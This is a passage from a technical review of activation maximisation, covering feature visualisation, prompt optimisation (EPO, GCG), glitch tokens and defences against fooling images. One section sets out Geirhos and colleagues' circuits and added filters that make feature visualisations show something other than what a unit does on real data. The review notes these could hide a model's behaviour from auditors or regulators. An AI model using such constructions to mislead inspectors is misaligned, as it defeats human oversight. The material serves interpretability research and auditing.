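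In the last task, synthetic images had a utility of only about 7 percentage points, no more than photographs. Combining the two kinds, or blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch, did not help either. Two simple rules that ignored the references reached 63%. One was to choose the copy in which the main object remained visible, and the other to choose the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. The study's two first authors, who knew the task well, did only 1 to 6 points better than the other participants.

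These results count against the claim that synthetic images give people a better grasp of causes. The images may still contain causal information that viewers cannot recognise. Covering a fixed square is also a crude intervention, because the square may hide more or less than the feature that matters. The synthetic images came from a search with priors, so neither experiment tested what people can learn from images made without them.

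Photographs are also more helpful than synthetic images in networks other than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task with two photographs to collect more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as references, people were about 80% accurate for each network. Synthetic images were less helpful in every network where they were tested. The team made none for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people substantially more than those from an ordinary one, but photographs were still far more helpful.

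Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand. The 80% figure is an upper estimate, because the test photographs were those that produced the most extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the team used photographs with less extreme activations.

Later evaluations often measure something else. Participants in the VITAL study, for example, did not have to predict activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of a unit's example images, such as "clarity", which estimates how easy it is to see what the examples have in common. User studies test whether these measures agree with human judgement. Such agreement makes the measures useful for rating thousands of units, but images with a clear theme can still mislead. Pictures of cows on grass, for example, could suggest that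 a unit responds to cows when it actually responds to grass.

### Networks built to show misleading images

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network's visualisations can be entirely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They call a visualisation method unreliable if it can produce the same picture for two units that behave differently on relevant test data. To demonstrate this, they built a "fooling circuit" of six units into GoogLeNet:

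- D responds to donuts and F to feathers, as in the original network.
- E is a separately trained classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a feature visualisation.
- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F + kE − k)
- A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A = F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A = D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation produces an image of a donut. The gradient flows only through B during the visualisation, so it carries no information about the feathers.

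The circuit depends on E, whose task is easy because the search begins with noise and its images remain distinguishable from photographs at every step. A small convolutional network classified 99.49% of new inputs correctly. The team then gave every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer such a circuit and could swap the units' visualisations at will, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation resemble the *Mona Lisa* by writing a picture into the weights of an added filter.

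A second method needs no classifier. To the output y of each unit in a layer of ResNet-50, the team added

Δy = max(0, v(x) + b)

where v(x) is the response of a new filter and b is a negative constant. They made b low enough to keep Δy at zero for natural images. Optimised images usually reach much higher activations, so Δy becomes positive during the search and determines the result. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change at all.

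In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the activations for photographs and optimised images were closer together. The same method still worked on this network, but it lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 63.8%.

Both manipulations require full control of the network, which Geirhos and colleagues say may rarely be plausible. But a company might want to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, so the researchers advise against relying on feature visualisation when auditing someone else's model. A search that stops at an activation typical of photographs might avoid the silent units, but they expect that a manipulator could adapt to this. They also cite Bareeva and colleagues, who changed a network's visualisations by fine-tuning its existing weights.

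### Comparing activations inside the network

The fooling circuit works by sending photographs and optimised images along different paths. To find out whether something similar happens in ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in an unmodified GoogLeNet. They visualised units of the last layer, since it is known which class each of these should detect. For 10 random classes, they made 10 visualisations each and calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce in a layer. They then rescaled the result:

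similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, s_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another.

The similarity was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were no closer to those for a "cat" visualisation than to those for a photograph of a pizza. An ordinary change in the data does not seem to explain this, because in a collection of photographs without any ImageNet classes, two images of the same class still had much more similar activations in all but the last few layers.

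Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than this conclusion, because the test compares activations without tracing the paths that produced them, and it covers only one visualisation method and one network. The test also favours realistic images to some extent. Photographs of a class share backgrounds and lighting as well as the features that matter, so an image of the relevant features alone would score lower. But missing backgrounds probably do not explain a similarity near zero across so many layers.

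Passing the test does not guarantee that an image is faithful either, as the team acknowledges. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass even if the unit did not respond to cows. Photographs that strongly activate the unit pass by definition, but someone manipulating the network can make them misleading too. With a less negative b, the added filter would also respond to the top few percent of photographs and could change which of them rank highest. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Nanfack and colleagues have already changed a network's top images without changing its feature visualisations.

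### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect search could guarantee. Suppose that the inputs and outputs of a function f have values between 0 and 1. A user receives the inputs at which f is lowest and highest, together with f's values there, f_min and f_max, and tries to predict f(x) for other inputs. Always guessing halfway between f_min and f_max gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. The researchers proved theorems about when a user can be sure of doing better.

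| What the user knows about f | Guaranteed to predict f(x)? | Guaranteed to tell whether f(x) is closer to f_max or f_min? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| Its maximum steepness | No | Only if the steepness is small |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

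Two functions of an image with only two pixels illustrate the problem:

f(x) = x₁ and f′(x) = 1 − x₂

The functions f and f′ can both have their lowest value, 0, at (0, 1) and their highest, 1, at (1, 0). A user who sees only these points cannot distinguish the functions. But at (1, 1), f is 1 and f′ is 0, so any single prediction of the value there is wrong by at least ½ for one of them.

The result in this example depends on which inputs the search allows. If the search limits the length of x instead of each pixel, as Erhan and colleagues did, it returns a multiple of (1, 0) for f and of (0, −1) for f′, which reveals the weights. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that regularisation could make affine functions predictable.

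The theorems also concern the worst case. They require accurate predictions for all inputs, including static, so one bad input breaks the guarantee, whereas a researcher usually wants good predictions for most photographs. The team argues that the counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but leaves open how often it does. The human studies are consistent with the theorems, since people can be right about many units without being guaranteed to be right about the next. Top photographs provide no general guarantee either, because different functions can share the same few highest points.

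The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, Geirhos and colleagues found that people predicted activations better when the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of a search (a rank correlation of −0.36). But the straightness of the whole search path was almost uncorrelated with people's accuracy (0.02), and the team calls the evidence preliminary.

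### Unrealistic images as evidence

An unrealistic optimum can still be informative, because it does strongly activate the network. The search can reveal that a unit depends on grass, which photographs of cows would hide. Borowski and colleagues point out that a unit may also respond to patterns people cannot see. The experiment with relabelled images suggests that such patterns occur in real photographs, so a prior that removes everything unnatural might remove the feature that drives the unit. Anyone worried about attacks also needs to know how the network responds to inputs that no camera would produce.

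The manipulated networks support this view in one respect. Unit A responds to donuts when the input looks like a feature visualisation, so the donut picture correctly shows a computation that photographs would never trigger. An auditor would still be wrong to conclude from the picture that A detects donuts in photographs.

An unrealistic image is therefore good evidence of what the network can respond to, but a separate test is needed to show whether the same pattern affects activation on real data. A researcher could add the pattern to photographs, or remove it, and measure the change in activation. For the grass unit, adding grass would raise the activation and adding a cow would not. For unit A, adding a donut to a photograph should have no effect, as long as E still classifies the result as natural.

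## Optimised prompts for language models

Researchers can also use activation maximisation on language models. The input is then a prompt, and the target can be a neuron, a direction or the logit of a possible next token. The search is difficult because it can't change text by a tiny amount. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can turn gradually from green to red, but there is nothing meaningful between the words "green" and "red".

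### Inputs that fall between tokens

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers freely, but almost no point in the embedding space matches a real token exactly. To get a prompt that consists of text, the researcher has to replace each optimised embedding with that of a real token, which can eliminate the high activation that the optimisation achieved.

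Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, a and b, and that the activation to be maximised is f = a·b. One token has the embedding (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), so both give an activation of 0. The point halfway between them gives 0.25, and an unconstrained search could continue to (10, 10), which gives 100. If the researcher then replaces that point with either token, the activation returns to 0.

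Bäuerle and Wexler tried to close this gap gradually. They used a technique called the Gumbel-softmax trick, which gives the model a mixture of token embeddings at each position. The weight of token i in the mixture is

w_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where the search adjusts the scores z and the temperature T falls over time. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, but at T = 0.1 the top token has 99.995%. By the end, the mixture is almost a single token, so snapping should change little.

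This method gave unpredictable results on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each search started from one of the ten sentences that activated the neuron most in a large collection of text, yet many searches failed to return to their starting activation. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish.

Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons for the failure of the optimisation. In a search that changed only one word, the best choice was "hands", but it had a low weight in the mixture early on, and the falling temperature then ruled it out. The search ended with a choice among three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but hardly at all to the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Gradient ascent is unlikely to find such a peak, because the gradient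 at nearby points does not lead to it.

The optimisation target may also correspond poorly to words. Baeumel (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT’s Neurons Using Feature Textualization*, found that single BERT neurons do not represent clear-cut units of language such as words.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, avoided snapping by testing only prompts made of real tokens. They also wanted readable results, and expected a search for activation alone to return gibberish, because fluent text makes up a tiny part of all possible prompts. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), therefore looks for the prompt t that maximises

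L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) · Σ −log p(t_{i+1} | t_1, …, t_i)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. The term after the minus sign is λ times the prompt's average cross-entropy and acts as a prior. Unlike most priors for images, it comes from a model that estimates probabilities directly.

The best value of λ differs from neuron to neuron, and nobody can tell in advance what it is. EPO therefore works with eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once and keeps one prompt for each:

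1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of L_λ with respect to every possible token at every position. This estimates how much a swap would help. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt. In each copy, pick a random position and replace the token there with one of its 512 candidates.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies, and for each λ keep the copy with the highest L_λ. One copy can win for several values of λ.
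5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, draw a new λ at random, keep only the prompt that is best for it, and discard the other seven.

The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but a swap is a large change, so the estimates are often wrong. EPO therefore uses the gradient only to pick candidates, then measures the real activation of each copy. A full run tests 76,800 copies, out of more than 10^56 possible prompts, in about 200 seconds on one graphics card. With λ set to 0 and a single prompt, EPO is the same as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on adversarial attacks.

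Step 5 includes restarts because the search often gets stuck. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone produces nonsense, so the search cannot reach the word one swap at a time. A restart makes the results worse at first, but Thompson and colleagues report that they are usually much better after about ten more rounds.

### What fluency costs

The trade-off is easiest to see when the target is the model's next word. For the target word "dog", Thompson and colleagues maximised the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. They rejected prompts that contained "dog", since the search would otherwise often just repeat it. They used Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights, both as the target model and to measure fluency. The table gives some of the results from two runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so a perplexity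 of 72 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 72 equally likely tokens.

| Logit difference | Probability of "dog" relative to the likeliest other token | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 0.2 times | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 2.6 times | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
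| 3.24 | 26 times | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.57 | 97 times | 6,718 | canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The |

The value of λ determines which of these prompts is best. At λ = 10, L_λ is highest for the prompt that ends in "startle your". At λ = 1, it is highest for "canine not running is shown", and at λ = 0.1 for the garbled version in the last row. The highest-scoring prompt had a logit difference of 4.62, only 0.05 more than the garbled one's, but nearly three times its perplexity.

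These perplexities look high partly because the prompts are short and give the model little context. In the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained, passages of 12 tokens have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore regard any prompt with a cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity below about 400, as within the distribution. This limit is generous, since it admits the "canine not running" prompt with a perplexity of 208, which few people would call natural English.

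The amount of activation lost by requiring fluent prompts varies greatly from one neuron to another. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons and published every prompt on the trade-off curve. If a researcher accepts only prompts with a perplexity below 100, the best remaining prompt keeps 84% of the highest activation for one neuron but only 6% for another. Raising the limit to 112 would increase the second figure to 58%. A single cut-off can thus exclude a much stronger prompt that is only just over the limit, which is a good reason to keep the whole curve.

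Some words in a fluent prompt are there only for fluency. To find which tokens matter, the team replaced each one with 32 alternatives and measured how far the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, whereas one in layer 17 depended on earlier ones. This is a simple version of the removal test proposed above for images.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one Pythia neuron, number 5 in layer 10, starting from different random prompts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, so a single run can miss nearly everything a neuron responds to.

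Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 contained a phrase for introducing an example. The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". It responded strongly to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample". The team notes that finding "exmaple" in real text would require scanning a large dataset.

Other prompts combined several of these phrases, as in "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example". Thompson and colleagues call these adversarial and suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. Such combinations are almost absent from real text, so they reveal little about what usually activates the neuron, but they help explain how it computes its response. The misspelling "Exmaple" is also rare in the data, but it is realistic because people do make this mistake.

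The label "example neuron" fits only the neuron's highest activations. Many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to 5, and a researcher who looked only at the highest-activating prompts would miss them. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 had no clear theme even at its highest activations. It responded to words like "modules" and "subsystem", to numbered list items and to "depending".

Thompson and colleagues write that EPO consistently reaches higher activations than real text does. For the "example" neuron, they compared EPO's prompts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most among 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the EPO prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher. In another experiment, they chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for text whose activations extended furthest along each one. EPO did best when fluency did not matter, but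 when they accepted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile scored slightly higher. EPO's advantage for these targets therefore came from prompts unlike the training data.

### ContextBench

To compare methods, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) assembled *ContextBench*, a set of 205 SAE latents from two language models and 500 tasks based on short stories. They also tried to improve EPO by changing more than one token at a time. Every 50 rounds, their variant EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to the language model GPT-4o and adds its suggestions to the search. Another variant, EPO-Inpainting, uses LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 rounds, this variant keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, keeps each of the others with a probability of 25%, and lets LLaDA fill in the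 rest.

For the latents, the target was the highest activation at any token in the prompt. The team counted only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and divided each activation by the highest activation in a set of real examples. They also tested GPT-4o alone as a competing method, giving it a published description of each latent and the real examples.

| Method | Average relative activation | Share of latents on which it beats standard EPO |
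|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| Standard EPO | 3.11 | – |
| GCG | 2.11 | 6% |
| Real examples | 0.85 | 4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 3% |

All three versions of EPO beat the real examples on at least about 95% of the latents. The differences between the versions are less certain. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting's 60% runs from 50.5% to 69.6%, and the interval for EPO-Assist's 57% includes 50%. The percentages also match those in an appendix that covers only the 102 latents from one of the two models, Gemma. The averages may be unreliable because one real example has a relative activation of 35, although the maximum for real examples should be 1.

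The choice of target affects these results too. When Graham and colleagues maximised the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest value at one token, standard EPO beat the real examples on 67% of the latents, while EPO-Inpainting beat them on only 50%. This is probably because a high average requires most of the words to contribute, whereas a high peak needs only one strongly activating word, so the others can be chosen to make the prompt fluent.

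Some of the prompts corrected earlier ideas about what a latent responds to. The real examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its published description did not make this clear, so GPT-4o wrote prompts about the wrong thing.

In the story tasks, a method rewrites one sentence so that a different word becomes the likely ending. For example, a hiker reaches a summit "triumphant", and the method must make "injured" more likely. EPO changed a sentence about checking the forecast and packing extra water to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." The 500 tasks come from 100 handwritten stories with five target words each, but the main comparison uses only one word per story.

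EPO-Assist beat standard EPO on 69% of the stories. GPT-4o alone beat standard EPO on 87.5% and EPO-Assist on 83%, but it was given the target word, whereas the GPT-4o inside EPO-Assist was not. EPO-Inpainting was not run on the stories because it needs a separate score for each token.

The stories also show that a search can satisfy a target without doing what the researcher wanted. In one story, economists study a politician's healthcare plan and find it "sound". The target word is "rash", meaning hasty. EPO's sentence was "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles and fever make "rash" more likely in the medical sense. This nonsensical sentence satisfies the target because the target is only a difference between two logits, which does not depend on the meaning of "rash".

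Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand and found one in which EPO used a double meaning in this way. A more common shortcut was to include the target word in the sentence, which EPO did in 8 of the 20 stories and EPO-Assist in 2. This resembles the images that raised CLIP's score by including the description as written text. Banning the target word easily prevents this shortcut, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog", but banning "rash" would not have removed the mention of shingles.

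### Cross-entropy as a measure of fluency

Both projects use cross-entropy as a substitute for human judgement. Graham and colleagues asked people to rate the fluency of some of the texts and found a correlation of 0.94 between the ratings and negative cross-entropy. This is strong evidence that cross-entropy ranks such texts roughly as people do. Minimising cross-entropy may still not produce good prose, because a search can find texts with low cross-entropy that people would rate poorly, even if such texts are rare in a sample.

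Repetition is the best-known exception. Suppose a prompt consists of one word repeated 12 times. The first occurrence might contribute 10 to the cross-entropy, but the model soon assigns the repeated word a high probability, so the others might contribute only 0.5 each. The average would then be 15.5/12, or about 1.3, far below the 3.7 of ordinary passages. Graham and colleagues therefore set a lower limit of 3 as well as an upper limit, much like the two-sided test for the typical set.

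The benchmark's upper limit of 9 is rather high. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, so the garbled "dog" prompt, with a perplexity of 6,718, would pass. The comparison is not exact because the two projects used different models and prompts of different lengths, but some outputs that count as fluent in the benchmark may be hard to read.

The fluency measure also depends on the language model that supplies the probabilities. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models led to prompts that people understood better. The model that measures fluency can differ from the one under study, but it must divide text into the same tokens so that both models' gradients refer to the same token choices.

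### Tokens that training left out

Researchers can sometimes count how often a token occurs in a language model's training data, whereas they can only estimate how rare a photograph is. If the count shows that a token hardly ever occurs, training can't have determined how the model responds to it.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found tokens that trigger unusual responses while optimising prompts for GPT-2. They grouped the model's 50,257 tokens by the similarity of their embeddings and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group. The same odd strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute". A version of GPT-3 output evasions, insults or unrelated words in response to similar requests.

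They then asked this GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that it had trouble repeating. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments that the model completed, such as "bsite", which became "website". The remaining 133 or so produced the strange behaviour.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that these tokens had played very little part in training. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, learns its vocabulary from a collection of text by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens. If the model is then trained on different text, some tokens may never appear in its training data. Commenters on the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several of the strings to usernames on a Reddit forum where people count upwards. The most active members had posted tens of thousands of comments or more,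 each containing only a number. One commenter thought it likely that the tokeniser had learned from this data, but that the data was filtered out before the model was trained.

In most models, a token's input embedding affects the training error only when the token occurs in the input. If it never occurs, the embedding keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. The same is true of the weights for unused pixel directions in Melamed and colleagues' networks. When a prompt contains such a token, the later layers receive an input they were not trained to handle.

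In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a test for under-trained tokens. For most models, they flagged tokens whose input embeddings were unusually short. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same embeddings to read and predict tokens. For those, they measured how closely each embedding pointed in the direction shared by tokens known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary, and confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability always stayed below 1%.

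Because the language model OLMo has public training data, Land and Bartolo could compare their measures with how often each token actually occurred in it. The two correlated strongly across ten orders of magnitude. When they applied the repetition test to 49,575 tokens, the model gave 191 of them a probability below 1%. Of these, 175 were among the 2% of tokens that the measures ranked as most suspicious.

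Every model tested had some under-trained tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Apart from a large vocabulary, the main cause was a mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's. The 6.7-billion-weight version of Pythia, whose tokeniser was trained on the same data as the model, had 14 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo, which uses nearly the same tokeniser but different training data, had 178. One document can be enough to create such a token. In StarCoder2, a model for program code, several long tokens came from a single file that demonstrated how long a variable name can be.

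Under-trained tokens matter for prompt optimisation because a search like EPO can pick any token in the vocabulary. An activation that depends on one may come mostly from the token's random starting embedding, so it is sensible to exclude these tokens beforehand. The problem should be small for Thompson and colleagues' results, because the smaller Pythia model has few such tokens. But excluding them does not make a prompt realistic. Gibberish can consist entirely of common tokens in an order nobody has written, which counts of individual tokens cannot detect.

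### Whether models find meaning in unnatural prompts

A prompt that people cannot read may still mean something to a model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this by searching for unreadable versions of ordinary texts. For a text S, they looked for the string x that maximises

Σ log P_M(S | x, task)

where the sum runs over two language models M and several tasks, such as translating x back into natural language. The search started from the words of S in random order, with exclamation marks inserted, and then swapped one token at a time with the help of gradients, much as EPO does.

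The team gave models these strings and asked ordinary questions about them. Some questions were about invented people or companies, so the models could not answer from memory. Others were simple arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Questions | Models | Original text | Shuffled starting text | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
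| Facts | Five others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | The two used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | Five others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The strings contained information that five models other than the original two could use. On the facts, the optimised strings recovered about 59% of the accuracy these models lost through shuffling, and on the arithmetic they recovered 44%. Duan and colleagues conclude that models ignore the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the relevant ones. Many of the relevant tokens are words from the original. For example, the string for a sentence about the share price of GoldMine Inc. still contains "price", "Inc." and "20%".

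The results of Duan and colleagues show that an unreadable prompt can have meaning for a model, and that a researcher cannot tell whether it does by looking at it. This doesn't imply that gibberish from EPO or GCG has a hidden meaning, because Duan and colleagues searched for strings that a model could translate back, which had to preserve the meaning of a text. A search for a neuron's highest activation has no such requirement.

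Gibberish that was not derived from any original text would be a useful comparison. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes generating it by having a language model write instructions that are 65% to 90% invented words and symbols. If such a prompt changes a model's answers, the model cannot be recovering a hidden sentence from it.

Duan and colleagues also trained three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, after replacing the instructions with unreadable versions. In a test of general helpfulness, these models won 47% to 52% of comparisons with models trained on the readable instructions. This resembles the experiment in which a network learned to classify real photographs from images whose labels looked wrong to people. But the answers in the training data were still readable, and a model can learn much from answers alone. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B scored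 60% after training with empty instructions and 58% with unreadable ones. Gemma-2-9B scored 50% with empty instructions and 67% with unreadable ones, and Llama-3-70B scored 56% and 69%. For these last two models, the unreadable instructions seem to have contributed something that the answers did not.

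## Detecting unrealistic inputs and training networks to resist them

The priors described so far restrict the search and leave the network unchanged. Researchers can also let the search run freely and defend the network against the inputs it finds. They can reject inputs that seem unrealistic, repair them before the network processes them, or train the network to respond less to them.

A defence that stops one set of images may not stop the next, because the search can run again with the defence in place. Many detectors failed once researchers adapted the search to evade them. The most informative experiments therefore repeat the search against the defended system.

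### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to teach networks to recognise fooling images. They evolved CPPN images to fool one network, added them to the training set as an extra class, and trained a new network. They then evolved images to fool the new network.

On MNIST, the extra class started with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as each digit has, and each later round of training added 1,000. The second network, trained with this class, was as easy to fool as the first. Fifteen rounds did not help either, although fooling images then made up a quarter of the training set.

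On ImageNet, retraining worked much better. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number in an ordinary class, and the network's median confidence in evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling. They suspect that a network can tell CPPN images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits. This is plausible, since digits and many CPPN images are both made of simple shapes.

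To find out what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, the team showed it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder. The network classed 45 of them as fooling images, although it had never seen pictures like them, so it had apparently learned the general style of CPPN images. The fall to 11.7% therefore shows resistance to one way of encoding images. It may be little evidence of resistance to gradient ascent on pixels, which produces different kinds of images. The 45 pictures are also false alarms if the aim is to reject only images that people cannot recognise.

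Another way to reject fooling images is to require several networks to agree. Averaging the confidence of three ImageNet networks made fooling harder, but fooling images still reached 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. To reach that average, each network's confidence must be at least 70%, because the other two can contribute at most 100% each. The median confidence over all classes was 65.2% after 4,000 generations, compared with 88.1% for a single network after 5,000. Two of the three networks, AlexNet and CaffeNet, had nearly the same design, so a more varied ensemble might do better.

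### Lowering confidence away from the data

A classifier without an extra class can signal doubt by giving every class the same probability. Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that encourage this. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a term for noise images z to the usual training loss:

minimise average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of log max_l p_l(z)

The first average runs over training images x with correct labels y. The second is lowest when the network assigns every class the same probability, or 10% each for ten classes. The team set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with blurred noise.

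The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first searches near each noise image for the image u that gives the highest confidence. It then lowers the confidence at u instead of at z:

max log max_l p_l(u) subject to |u_i − z_i| ≤ 0.3 for every pixel value i

This search took 40 steps during training. For the final test, the team ran a new 200-step search against each finished network. The table gives the average probability of the most probable class for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

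| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Optimised noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

CEDA seemed to solve the problem, but a new search again found inputs that fooled the network. ACET held up against the longer search, and its error on real test images was no higher than that of ordinary training. Neither method lowered confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects. Both methods train the network on noise, which these photographs do not resemble.

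ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, although the networks had not trained on any. The examples were still hard to detect by their confidence, since a randomly chosen real image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen adversarial one only 51% of the time, hardly better than chance.

ACET also does not remove high confidence everywhere. Hein and colleagues' theorem on inputs far from the origin still applies, because ACET changes the network's weights but not its type. In the test with scaled-up and clipped noise described earlier, the CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET gave more than 95% confidence to only 3.4% of the images, but the network trained on house numbers still did so for 50.2%.

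For activation maximisation, ACET's larger limitation is that it controls the classifier's probabilities but doesn't directly control its logits or hidden activations. If all ten logits are 50, every class has a probability of 10%, even though each logit is very high. A search for a high logit or a high activation in a hidden layer might therefore succeed even where ACET has given the classifier low confidence.

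### An extra class that wins far from the data

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the network's last layer so that an extra class wins far from the data. Let G(x) be the list of activations in the last hidden layer. An ordinary class c and the extra class have the logits

z_c = w_c·G(x) + b_c

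z_extra = w_extra·G(x)² + b_extra

where G(x)² squares each activation separately and all the weights in w_extra are positive. When the activations grow, the extra logit grows with their square and overtakes the others.

Suppose a network has one hidden activation g, an ordinary class has the logit 2g, and the extra class has the logit 0.01g². At g = 10, the logits are 20 and 1, so the network predicts the ordinary class. At g = 1,000, they are 2,000 and 10,000, so it predicts the extra class. Rashid and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on its weights, a ReLU network predicts the extra class far enough along almost every line away from the origin.

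The team trained the extra class on 300,000 varied images from outside the dataset. To test it, they set a threshold at which a network accepts 95% of real images and counted how many foreign inputs it accepted. Ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% of inputs scaled up by a factor of 10,000, and networks with the extra class accepted none.

The squared activations provide this guarantee, but apparently do not explain the method's success on more realistic images. On a mixture of other image datasets and noise, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 51.1% of the inputs. The new method reduced this to 6.0%, and an extra class with an ordinary logit reduced it to 5.7%. With CIFAR-100 as the real data, the corresponding figures were 77.2%, 25.9% and 27.5%. The ordinary extra class was unreliable only on inputs far from the real data. For one kind of scaled input, it accepted an average of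 20% over five CIFAR-10 runs, with a spread consistent with one run accepting every input and the other four accepting none.

The guarantee has limited value for images because pixel values are bounded. A search that stays within the valid range may never reach the region where the extra class is guaranteed to score highest. Rashid and colleagues leave training on adversarial examples to future work. They tested the network on fixed sets of out-of-distribution inputs and did not search for inputs that fool it after training.

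### Repairing images with a diffusion model

Purification changes an input before classification instead of rejecting it. PixelDefend did this with a PixelCNN, and later methods use diffusion models. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes how DiffPure, the first widely known diffusion-based method, adds a small amount of noise to the image and then runs the model's denoising process to recover a clean one.

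Adding noise in many small steps has the same effect as one larger step,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

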